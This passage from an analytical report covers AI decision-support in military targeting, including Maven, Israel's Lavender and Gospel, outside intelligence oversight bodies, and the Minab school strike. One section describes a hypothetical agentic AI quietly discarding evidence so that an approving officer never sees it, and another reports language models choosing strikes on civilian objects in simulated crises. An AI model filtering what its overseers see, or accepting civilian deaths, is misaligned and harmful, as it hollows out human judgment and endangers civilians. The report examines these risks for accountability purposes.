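### What the software does and what the officer sees

The table applies the procedure to the warehouse. Public accounts of Maven describe software that merges data, ranks targets and matches them with weapons. Similar software could plausibly perform the other functions.

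| Step | Can the commander skip it? | What software can do | What the approving officer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomination | No | Merge calls, images and records, and rank the warehouse above other buildings | A proposed building and perhaps a score, without the material that the software ranked too low to show |
| Vetting | Yes | Find earlier intelligence reports on the site | The agencies' votes, or nothing if the commander skipped the step |
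| Validation and legal advice | No, but a general or admiral can do it | Compare the building with the no-strike list and summarize the folder | A lawyer's recommendation and any restrictions |
| Estimate of civilian harm | Not under doctrine, if the weapon is a bomb or missile | Look for signs of residents and model the blast | An estimate based on the residents and buildings on record |
| Approval of the list | No, but the commander can delegate it | Rank targets and suggest units and weapons | A ranked list, with the folders behind it |

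Software has the best chance of saving lives in the harm estimate. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Palantir engineers have demonstrated a tool that searches several data sources for civilians in or beside a proposed target. In the warehouse case, it might detect phones that stay on the upper floor every night. But if the family has no phones, it might find nothing, and an officer could easily read "no civilians detected" as "no civilians present". She would need to know which sources the tool had searched and how recent they were.

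### Who may sign since 2025

Military staff may have to get permission from Washington before attacking someone, even if they have prepared the target folder carefully. Since early 2025 they have needed permission less often.

Lamothe reported in the *Washington Post* that the Trump administration had lowered the level of approval required for many airstrikes and raids. Hegseth confirmed the change by posting an earlier CBS News report with the word "Correct". Air Force Times (2025) reported that the new rule let high-ranking officers attack a target without White House approval if it already had an official terrorist designation. Officials usually designate a group or a known leader, so an officer would still have to decide whether a particular man or building belonged to the group. Decision-support systems now help to make that judgment.

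The Pentagon does not appear to have published the lowest rank that may approve a strike on a target proposed by software. Rules of engagement can let commanders delegate permission to use particular weapons or tactics, as Just Security explains, so that rank may differ by region and weapon.

Military leaders had complained that the Biden White House took too long to decide on targets that might disappear within hours. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that in 2015 planners of the air campaign in Syria said approving a target could take more than 45 days. An officer near the fighting may also know more than an official in Washington. But an official told CBS News that the lower threshold and wider choice of targets inherently raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian casualties.

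Delegation can make accountability clearer, since one named officer decides instead of a committee. That works only if the officer has time to review the target folder and colleagues who will challenge it. Human Rights Watch (2026) accuses the Pentagon under Hegseth of deliberately weakening the posts and procedures meant to keep US forces within the laws of war. Just Security points out that he has tried to dismantle the Pentagon's work on reducing civilian harm while pressing for AI to speed up targeting.

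### How agentic AI moves judgment earlier

An officer can decide carefully and still be wrong because someone else chose what she read. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, applies this point to agentic AI.

Older fusion software follows rules people set in advance, such as raising an alert when a vehicle crosses a line. An agent built on a language model could take a plain instruction such as "find where the group keeps its rockets", break it into smaller tasks, choose which sensors and reports to consult, and judge when it had enough evidence to bring a person in. It could also use its memory of earlier cases to decide how much confidence to require from a source. An analyst or commander would once have made most of these choices.

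In the warehouse case, an agent might give little weight to the call about the trucks stopping because the transcript was poor. It might also trust the old facility record because similar records had been right before. The officer would then receive a clear summary that left out the call and the age of the record. She could still reject the warehouse, but she could not take the call into account.

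Davidovic compares a person who approves a target using evidence an agent selected to a prosecutor who relies on a police officer's account. The officer says that the suspect was seen nearby and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves his alibi. The prosecutor signs the charges in good faith. Anyone asking why an innocent man was charged would look first at what the officer left out. Davidovic's minimum test for human judgment is therefore whether it helps explain why a strike hit this target instead of another. If an agent selected the evidence, a final human approval may fail the test and be little more than "window-dressing".

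Commanders have always depended on subordinates who choose what to show them, so anyone making this argument has to explain how an agent differs from a good staff officer. One difference is that an investigator can question the staff officer, and a court can punish him for hiding evidence against a strike. Another is volume. A commander with doubts about one warehouse can ask for the rest of the file, but can't do that for hundreds of targets in a day. An agent could, however, log every report it read and discarded, which would be more complete than any analyst's memory, though someone would have to require the log and have time to read it. Davidovic doubts that people could supervise such agents in real time without relying on another AI tool.

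Davidovic concedes that the public does not know how far armed forces have gone with agents of this kind, and thinks a ban would be unrealistic. Davidovic instead recommends tougher testing, some fixed rules that the language model cannot reinterpret, and limits on how far human judgment may be from the outcome.

The choice of model is another early decision the approving officer may know nothing about. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had three language models play nations in 90 simulated crises. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. Across the models, the average simulated civilian toll accepted rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. These models are now old, none had been adapted for military use, and no person checked their choices, so the numbers do not predict Maven's behavior.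 The gap between the models is still a reason to record who chose the model and why.

### Lavender and Gospel

The most detailed account of people rapidly approving targets proposed by software comes from Gaza, and the Israeli military disputes it. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published it in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. In November 2023 he described the Gospel, which recommends buildings to attack. In April 2024, drawing on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, he described Lavender, which marks people as potential targets.

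According to those officers, Lavender scored most of Gaza's residents by how likely they were to be militants. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people, though the total depended on where commanders set the threshold. Staff checked several hundred cases by hand and found the system right about 90 percent of the time. The army then let officers rely on Lavender's lists, about two weeks into the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Officers said that in the first weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant.

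The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces could attack. It said analysts had to check independently that each target complied with international law and the military's own rules. It has acknowledged the Gospel, which it describes as a tool that recommends targets to human analysts.

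The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A database that scores people is a decision-support system if officers act on the scores, whatever its owner calls it. An army can require an independent check, and its officers can still spend only 20 seconds on it. Records of the threshold settings and of how long each officer had a file open could settle much of the dispute, but the military does not appear to have published them. No court seems to have ruled on the figures.

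Israel's own military data imply that 83 percent of the people its forces had killed in Gaza by May 2025 were civilians, according to Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death*. That percentage depends on how many of the dead the army had identified as fighters. It also includes civilians killed beside a correctly identified militant, so it is not Lavender's error rate. The Arab Reform Initiative treats AI as one of several causes of the death toll, along with the army's older targeting practices and the number of civilian deaths the army would accept.

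### What a signature can mean at 20 seconds

If the officers' figures are right, reviewing 37,000 people at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Ten officers working eight-hour shifts would finish in under three days. At ten minutes per person, they would need about 77 days. Under the American guideline of 20 targets per vetting request, the list would require 1,850 requests.

An error rate of 10 percent on a list of about 37,000 people means that about 3,700 of them were not militants. If staff checked 300 cases, chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 6.6 to 13.4 percent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The rate also applies only to the threshold in force when staff drew the sample. Lowering the threshold to lengthen the list would probably add people with weaker evidence against them and raise the error rate. The army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list,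 and the 3,700 do not include relatives and neighbors who died in attacks on others.

A 20-second check of whether the target is a man would catch wrongly marked women but no wrongly marked men. The officer could honestly sign that he had received the file and that the person in it was male, but not that the man was a militant, because he had not checked that and was relying on the result of the sample.

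A quick approval can be meaningful if it covers only a narrow question. Twenty seconds may be enough to confirm that a building is not on a no-strike list. But here, the people who set the threshold and permitted reliance on the scores decided who might die. An attribution record for each strike would have to name them as well as the officer who gave the final approval. If it named only that officer, and nobody could make the others explain their decisions, the result would be responsibility laundering.

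### The strike near Barisha

Accurate software can also contribute to a bad decision. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha in northwestern Syria. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reconstructs an attack on a vehicle about 300 meters away.

A 35-year-old farm laborer named Barakat was going home from an olive press with two friends. Most American surveillance was aimed at the compound. Maven's computer vision detected their vehicle, which human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

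The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. After an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released its results. Maven's part became public only in 2026, in the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

The software correctly detected a vehicle. Somebody then had to judge, during a raid and with most cameras pointed elsewhere, whether the men inside were a threat. The commander might have made the same decision if a soldier had spotted the vehicle, so the evidence does not show that Maven caused the deaths. But without the detection, the commander might not have faced that decision. An outsider examining Barakat's claim before 2026 would not have known to ask what the software had shown the commander or how certain the detection was.

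### Strikes and civilian deaths in Somalia

Shabibi's article also compares US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived. It is a joint project of The Intercept and Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm. In the Airwars version, *Maven's dawn* (2026), Shabibi follows Manson in dating the arrival to December 2017, at Baledogle air base. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures:

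| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly nine in 64 to just over 30 in 153, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance.

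Neither change can be attributed to Maven, because the rules for strikes changed at almost the same time. In March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" (Amnesty International, *The Hidden US War in Somalia*, 2019). Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The new rules removed that requirement, and The Intercept (2019) reported that they also reduced vetting by other government agencies. Officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Each of these changes could have increased strikes and deaths without any AI.

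The dates make it even harder to separate the effects. The looser rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period already includes some strikes under them. It would be fairer to compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

The military may not always know whether AI helped to find a target. After US strikes in Iraq in February 2024, a Central Command official, Schuyler Moore, said publicly that computer vision had helped to find targets. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. But Central Command later said it "did not know" what role AI had played, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026).

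Palantir told The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The Somalia figures do not support the claim that Maven protected civilians, but they do not rule it out, since looser rules might have caused even more deaths without it. Manson reports that Maven's first models detected objects correctly less than 30 percent of the time in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 percent. Those rates may not apply to Somalia, where the Pentagon had gathered the drone footage used to train the models.

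The military's casualty counts would not have been a reliable alternative. US Africa Command said that a strike near El Buur in April 2018 had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later, The Intercept (2019) reported, the command admitted that a woman and a child were among the dead and called this its first confirmed case of civilian casualties in Somalia. In 2025 it stopped releasing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm, according to *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026). By December 3, 2026, it had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia that year, about one every three days.

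## Inspecting the chain from outside

US Africa Command no longer releases casualty estimates, so anyone who doubts its account of a strike needs someone outside the command to examine the files. An outside inspector's ability to investigate the warehouse strike depends mostly on access to raw logs, technical staff, the right to publish, and protection from dismissal.

A summary of the case would record that a classifier flagged some delivery calls and a captain approved the folder. Only the raw logs would show what threshold somebody had set and which calls fell below it. The inspector also has to examine the software that writes the logs, because reviewers checked every search in the FBI's log and still missed those its filter never recorded. Without people who know how a classifier works, an inspector can confirm little more than that every form has a signature.

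An inspector's right to publish matters because secret findings mostly reach officials who already knew the facts. An inspector whom a president can fire at will also has a reason to avoid the most awkward question.

### Dismissals in the United States

Inspectors general work inside US departments but report to both the department's head and Congress. One wrote the account of the FBI's searches under the 2024 law. The defense secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from pursuing some inquiries into intelligence or operational plans, but the inspector general must then tell Congress.

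In January 2025 President Trump fired inspectors general across the government, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. The offices kept working under acting heads, who know that their predecessors were fired. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) connects the firings with the Pentagon's decision to end a program for reducing civilian harm. Before an attack, the program called for mapping where civilians were, and an inspector could have compared such a map with the target folder.

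The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board lost its quorum the same month, when Trump removed its three Democrats. One of the five seats was already empty, which left only Beth Williams, who had served in the Justice Department in Trump's first term. The dismissed members included Edward Felten, a computer scientist and the member best placed to examine an algorithm.

A judge declared the removal of Felten and Travis LeBlanc void in May 2025, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025), but Williams was still the board's only member in April 2026. Even without the firings, a president could have ended the quorum about a year later by not nominating anyone, because Felten's term was due to end in January 2026, as WLS-AM reported, and the third Democrat's had only days left when she was removed.

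The staff still publish reports, including one on Section 702 in 2026, under rules that the board adopted in October 2024, while it had a quorum. Senator Wyden dismissed the Section 702 report as Williams's call for more warrantless spying, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The board's spokesperson called such reports the work of professional staff. The staff's figures may well be right, but a full board could have published a dissent, as two members did in 2023. LeBlanc raised another concern in an interview with Just Security, noting that the European Union relied substantially on the board's independent reporting when it accepted American protections for Europeans' data.

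PCLOB does not seem to have published a test of any agency's AI model, although its staff have described the FBI's filter and the NSA's auditing software. In its *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the board addresses only its own use of AI and says it uses none.

### British questions about AI

In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) both approves warrants and inspects how agencies use them. Its commissioner during these events, Sir Brian Leveson, is a retired senior judge. IPCO carried out 393 inspections across some 600 public authorities in 2024, according to its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). Six outside experts, led by the computer scientist Dame Muffy Calder, advise it on technology and joined inspections at MI5, GCHQ and MI6. Computer Weekly questioned whether such a small group is equipped to oversee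 the agencies.

In March 2025, IPCO (2025) listed what it wants to know about agencies' AI, mainly whether the AI lets them investigate more people and whether it intrudes further on targets and bystanders. The list covers tools that help write warrant applications, analyze the results or decide what to delete, including AI features in ordinary office software. Inspectors now use the list on their visits. The technology panel also wrote IPCO's *AI Assessment Framework*, which has questions for each stage from the first idea for a model to the use of its results. The framework is neither the legal test nor IPCO's policy.

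The answers are not public. The 2024 annual report does not name any agency's AI system. It says the next report will include an update, but that report had not appeared on the office's list of reports by August 2026.

A dispute with the Foreign Office shows how much outside inspection depends on access to documents. In 2023 inspectors asked for documents that officials had cited when applying for permission to act overseas. The foreign secretary refused in July 2024, the first time a public authority had refused the commissioner, Leveson. He used his power to compel disclosure, and a new foreign secretary handed over the documents that September.

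The other case is worse because MI5 gave the inspectors a false answer. An officer had confirmed to a BBC journalist that a man known as Agent X worked for MI5, breaching its policy of neither confirming nor denying who works for it. MI5 twice assured the commissioner that it had kept to the policy. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) concludes that the courts were misled too, and that Agent X's own file held evidence that should have prompted further inquiry. MI5's director general has since begun a program of changes. An inspector who asks an agency whether its AI classifier works relies on the same kind of assurance, though this case did not involve AI.

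British oversight also depends on agencies reporting their own mistakes. The intelligence agencies reported 333 errors in 2024, up from 222 in 2023. Self-reporting works for a warrant with the wrong phone number, but if a model skips the call about the trucks stopping, there is no error for anyone to report.

Funding and publication are weaker points. The office's budget for 2025–26 fell by about 4 percent to £15.31 million, and it warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections. The prime minister decides, after consulting the office, what to leave out of its annual report. Leveson submitted the report in July 2025, and Parliament received it in December. The commissioner is harder to remove than an American inspector general, because in most circumstances both Houses of Parliament must approve the removal.

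### Dutch inspectors inside the system

The Netherlands divides oversight of its civilian and military intelligence services between two bodies. A board, the TIB, checks ministers' permissions before the services use their most intrusive powers, and a committee, the CTIVD, examines what the services then did. The committee's inspectors can work directly in the services' computer systems, according to CTIVD's *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026). The services' staff must answer the inspectors' questions, under oath if necessary, and the committee may bring in outside experts.

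CTIVD's *Filteren uit een ongerichte stroom gegevens* (2026) examines how the services decide which traffic to keep from the cables and satellite links they tap. The broadest filters might keep data about any device linked to an investigation of country X. Narrower filters look for something more specific, such as a type of malware, and the narrowest look for a known target's phone number.

The law's drafting history suggests that each filter works only on what the previous one let through, but the inspectors found that the services can apply all three to the whole stream. A phone number from an unrelated investigation can therefore pull out traffic that the services were permitted to intercept for country X, though that investigation also needs its own permission. The committee found this lawful but questioned whether lawmakers had foreseen it.

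It also found that the second employee who is supposed to check each filter sometimes checked only whether the code worked, not whether the filter matched what the minister had approved. Once, the services stored more data than their permission allowed because a filter was not specific enough for the stream they applied it to. The services now test filters before using them on a new stream, but the inspectors objected that this does nothing when a stream they already tap changes. Machine learning has the same problem, known as drift. A classifier that worked on six months of calls may fail when the callers start talking differently.

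Even with direct access, the inspectors could not establish whether the services kept only metadata (data about a message, such as its sender and time) when the permission limited them to it. Staff used "metadata" and "content" inconsistently, and a message's subject line could count as either.

The committee did not describe these filters as AI, and it left out automated analysis, the step where AI is most likely to matter. Under a separate permission for that analysis, intelligence teams can receive data caught by the broad filters, not just what the narrowest filters select. The committee has announced a separate inquiry into AI and automated data analysis but does not appear to have published any findings.

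A month earlier, CTIVD had reported on the services' bulk datasets, some of them bought from companies. Its *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026) found that employees could open restricted datasets without authority, or after their authority had ended, and that nobody had central control. CTIVD warned that AI could make the data more useful and the intrusion deeper.

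Ministers accepted most of the recommendations at least in part, according to the Dutch government's *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets* (2026). The services are building software that allows access to a dataset only while the permission for it is valid, and they are extending their logs. Both changes would help an inspector later.

The committee must publish its findings unless state secrets prevent it, and ministers cannot hold a report for long. They received the bulk data report on June 11 and sent it to parliament on July 1, ahead of the July 23 deadline recorded in the Dutch Interior Ministry's *Kamerbrief inzake aanbieding rapport nr. 84 van de CTIVD* (2026). In 2025, however, a report on the civilian service's treatment of one man went only to a parliamentary committee under the exception for secrets.

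The government plans to merge the two bodies. A merged body could use what inspectors learn about a filter when the services next ask for permission. It would also inspect activities it had approved itself, as the British office already does.

### Canada's unfinished review

Canada's Intelligence Commissioner, Simon Noël, decides whether ministers had reasonable grounds to authorize certain activities by the country's spy agencies. The Canadian Press (2026) reported that he received 14 authorizations in 2025, approving 13 and partly approving the other. He said the agencies had made adjustments or supplied more information in response to his concerns. This review is useful, but he judges the case a minister makes, and a minister may know no more than the captain did about how a model performs. He does not seem to have published findings on any particular AI system.

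The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency examines what agencies did. It is reviewing how they use and govern AI, but its *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still listed the work as in progress in December 2025, and no findings appear to be public.

The table rates the bodies that inspect after the fact, so it leaves out the TIB and the Intelligence Commissioner, which mainly judge requests in advance. The ratings are a judgment based on each body's legal powers and recent history.

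| Body | Raw logs | Technical staff | Right to publish | Protection from dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US inspectors general | Good, but the defense secretary can block some inquiries | Varies by office | Good, once secrets are out | Weak |
| US privacy board | Good in law | Weaker without Felten | Staff reports only | Weak |
| British commissioner | Good, after one refusal | Six advisers | Partial, through the prime minister | Good |
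| Dutch review committee | Very good, with direct access | Good, with outside experts | Good, except for secrets | Good |
| Canadian review agency | Good, except for cabinet secrets | Good | Good, once secrets are out | Good |

Of the five bodies, the Dutch committee rates best and has published the most about automated selection, but five is too few to prove that one caused the other.

### Telling lawmakers within 72 hours

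Legislatures can also inspect the chain if someone notifies them. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes a duty to notify an oversight committee within 72 hours of authorizing offensive cyber systems that can start an operation without a person's approval and might affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would confirm that officials had established which unit deployed the system and which commander was responsible, and that someone had assessed proportionality. It would also identify the targets and foreseeable side effects. The government would keep the evidence, and the committee would publish a redacted summary.

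U.S. law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive military operation, a category that mainly covers operations to kill or capture particular people. For offensive cyber operations, the law requires only a quarterly briefing.

Most legislatures could not lawfully receive the proposed notice. Malik and colleagues looked at committees in six countries and found that five have access to secrets and can meet behind closed doors. But the laws that grant this access often bar them from reviewing current operations. Australia's committee may not review particular operations at all, and Britain's can do so only if the prime minister agrees that the operation is over. Germany's oversees the intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units. Only the US intelligence committees qualify, and only for covert action. This is the researchers' own reading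 of the statutes. When they had three copies of a language model repeat the exercise, the copies matched their ratings exactly in only 53 percent of cases, though they too found one committee that qualified.

They propose adapting a Canadian rule. In Canada, a minister can block a committee of parliamentarians from reviewing a current operation, but must give reasons, and the bar ends when the operation does. Under their version, the committee would hold the authorization record from the start, even if it had to wait to examine it.

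A notice alone would tell lawmakers that someone had assessed proportionality, but not whether the assessment was sound. Malik and colleagues therefore want the committee to question the technical reviewers in closed session, since officials can easily write an uninformative summary but would struggle to maintain a false story under repeated questioning. They say they know of no direct test of this idea. Such questioning also requires a committee with time and staff, and Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee (2025) complains of the "long-standing inadequacy" of its own resources and remit.

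The proposal would not apply to the warehouse strike, because a captain approved it. Congress could extend the proposal to software that nominates targets, but a single notice about Maven might then cover a whole war. At the pace of the first day in Iran, US and Israeli forces would have struck more than 3,000 targets before the 72 hours ran out.

Members of Congress could read the surveillance court's secret 2026 opinion but could not explain it to the public. Any leverage they had came from Section 702's expiry date, because the government needed their votes to renew the law. A notice to Congress about a targeting system would carry similar weight if the system's funding also expired on a fixed date unless lawmakers voted to renew it.

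## Reconstructing the decision after a strike: the Minab school

On the first morning of the Iran war, February 28, 2026, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school shared a block with a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. An American analyst had apparently identified the building as a school years earlier, but the people who prepared the target list listed it as military.

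The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not released the report. Anyone can check satellite images of the school, but almost everything known about the American decision comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. Their accounts mostly agree, though several outlets may have relied on the same few people.

### The school and the dead

The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* gives the fullest account of the morning, using video, satellite images and interviews with people in touch with the families. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. When the news reached Minab, school staff phoned parents to ask them to collect their children, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country would close. The strike came at around 10:45, according to the provincial governor (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

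One father heard the explosions ten minutes after picking up his 10-year-old son. He had offered a lift to two young relatives, who said their own father was on his way. Munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound, and the public still does not know how many munitions hit the school.

Final counts of the dead range from 157 to 182. On the evening of the strike, doctors at the local hospital estimated that they had at least 108 bodies and warned that this was probably too low. Iranian state media later gave a figure of 168, but American outlets disagree about what it covers. The Associated Press reports it as the total, while a CNN story on KSL, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, reports 168 children and 14 teachers killed. Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 dead, and the Inquirer at least 175. In a July letter published by Senator Schiff's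 office (2026), senators put the toll at at least 175 people, including about 120 children.

Airwars, a British monitoring group, spent months matching names to the dead. It identified 157 people: 123 children, all 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff and five parents. It puts the total between 157 and 168. This is the firmest count because it is based on names. It also makes 168 much more plausible as the total than as the number of children, since 168 children would mean Airwars had missed 45.

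### How the school stayed on the target list

| Link | Record | Who could see it before the strike | What the public account rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall separates the school from the base, 2013–2016 | Satellite images and, later, the school's website | Anyone | The images and the website |
| Analyst notices the change, 2019 | A note in an intelligence tool | The tool's users, but apparently not target planners | Anonymous officials |
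| Building stays listed as military | An entry in the official target database | Target planners and commanders | Anonymous officials |
| Databases warn that intelligence is old | The warnings | Senior commanders | Anonymous sources |
| Intelligence agencies vet the target, if asked | The agencies' votes | The command's staff | Nothing public |
| Commander approves the list | The approved list | The command's staff | Almost nothing public |

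In 2013 the building was part of the naval compound. By 2016, according to an Amnesty International study of satellite images that Air Force Times cited, a wall separated it from the compound and the school had its own entrance. More than 30 schools in Iran share its name, and they mainly serve families tied to the Guard and other state institutions. Some of the pupils in Minab were officers' children, but they were still civilians. The school had a website and was active on social media. A planner could have found it with an ordinary web search, but an entry marked as military gave no reason to do one.

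The analyst's note dates from 2019. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes a *Los Angeles Times* report that the analyst flagged changes at the site in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official target database. A US official similarly told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years ago, but that the discovery had not spread widely enough among the agencies and staffs involved.

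Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, gives a different account. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, he wrote that the analyst's concerns "were not heeded" and asked why they were ignored and what formal procedures analysts have for reporting such concerns. The difference affects who is to blame. If a planner read the note and dismissed it, the planner made a decision and can be asked about it. If no planner ever saw it, the fault lies with whoever left two systems unconnected for years. The tool's access log might show which happened, but the Pentagon has not said who opened the note, or whether the analyst had any way to correct the database directly.

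### The database and its late replacement

The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the official database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated successor, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office pointed to long-standing deficiencies in 2020. The problems were not limited to Iran, since target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. An agency spokesperson did not address the delay directly but pointed to the thoroughness of its analysts.

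Old imagery, a common explanation for the error, doesn't fully account for it. The *New York Times* reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The wall had stood for at least three years by then, and the analyst noticed that the site had changed that same year. An image from 2019 should have shown the change to anyone who looked for it. The label, which was older than the image, was probably the more serious problem.

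Reports disagree about what the label was. The Decoder describes a military naval facility. According to Newser's summary of a *Washington Post* report, people familiar with the operation said the building was labeled a factory and that planners may have confused it with a nearby arms depot. The database entry would show what the label was and who last changed the entry.

A former senior defense official said in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that a building in the database may not be reviewed again until someone considers striking it. The Minab building apparently got more attention. Staff reviewed its entry several times over the years without updating it, according to the *Los Angeles Times*, and Kaine wrote that the military kept revalidating the building as a legitimate target. Each review would have made the entry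 look more thoroughly checked, even if the reviewer only confirmed that the building was still there.

The no-strike list should have been a separate safeguard. Wes Bryant, who led civilian harm assessments at a Pentagon center for protecting civilians, told the Associated Press that officials knew during his time there that the list was out of date. Bryant, one of the few people to speak on the record, lost his job in the cuts and is a fierce critic of Hegseth, but his account is consistent with the official's statement that target developers did not know the building was a school.

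### Warnings, vetting and approval

Shortly before the attack, commanders had one more chance to catch the error. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a July CNN report by Cohen, says that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which draws on CNN's reporting, says that analysts could not update all the information in time.

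These claims are the most damaging in the case and rest entirely on anonymous sources. If they are true, somebody knew the data might be wrong and went ahead. Nobody has said publicly who that was, whether the system required a reason, or whether the warning concerned this building or a whole batch of targets. The scope of the warning matters because a commander who clears hundreds of warnings at once may not have judged, or even looked at, any one building.

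According to Kaine, the school was on a preselected list, so the rush also happened before the war. The planners may therefore have had time to ask the intelligence agencies to vet the target. The Decoder reports that Maven suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. At the guideline of 20 targets per request, vetting them all would have taken about 50 requests, a lot of work but possible with a few weeks' notice.

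US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the Middle East, reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it asked for vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping vetting for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. But the 2018 manual told commanders to reserve vetting for doubtful targets, and a building that the database placed on a naval base might not have seemed doubtful. The one analyst who doubted the target had recorded those doubts where planners apparently did not see them.

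Even if CENTCOM had asked, the Defense Intelligence Agency would have been voting on its own outdated data. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency would have been more likely to catch the mistake, because its analysts work with images and might have recognized a schoolyard.

The Pentagon has not named the officer who approved the strike. CNN refers only to senior commanders, and Israel has said it neither carried out nor vetted the attack. Commanders approve whole lists of targets at once, so that officer may never have opened the folder on this building.

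### What part AI played

People suspected AI almost immediately because the Pentagon was relying on Maven to find and rank targets in Iran. CENTCOM declined to tell the *Washington Post* whether AI had a role, citing the investigation. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that people, not software, were at fault.

That account is convincing about the origin of the error. The building changed use by 2016, the note dates from 2019, and the database is about 40 years old. Anthropic's model Claude became part of Maven only in late 2024. A staff without AI, working from the same entry, could have chosen the same building. Defense One (2026) also cautions against treating Claude as the system that picked the targets, since it is one part of the much larger Maven platform.

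The case against AI is about volume. Software that produces 1,000 targets in a day gives analysts far more than they can recheck, so an error that would once have sat unused in a database is much more likely to lead to a strike. Semafor itself notes that automation increases the possible number of strikes and, at worst, of deadly mistakes. If commanders approved targets despite warnings because the list was long, its length helped cause the strike, even if every target on it came from a human analyst's old entry.

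People have described this as overreliance on AI. Officers may have trusted a ranking that the software produced, which would be automation bias. But if CNN's sources are right, the computer systems also produced the warnings and people overrode them, so on that point officers relied on software too little. The investigators' conclusions about this will stay uncertain until the Pentagon publishes their report.

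Maven's records could do much to clarify the software's part in the strike. They might show whether it ranked the school, how high, and whether the officer who saw the target also saw how old the data was. Maven's part was small if it only displayed a target that planners had listed years earlier, but if it moved the building up the list, it helped determine that the school would be hit on the first day.

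### Fewer specialists and more software

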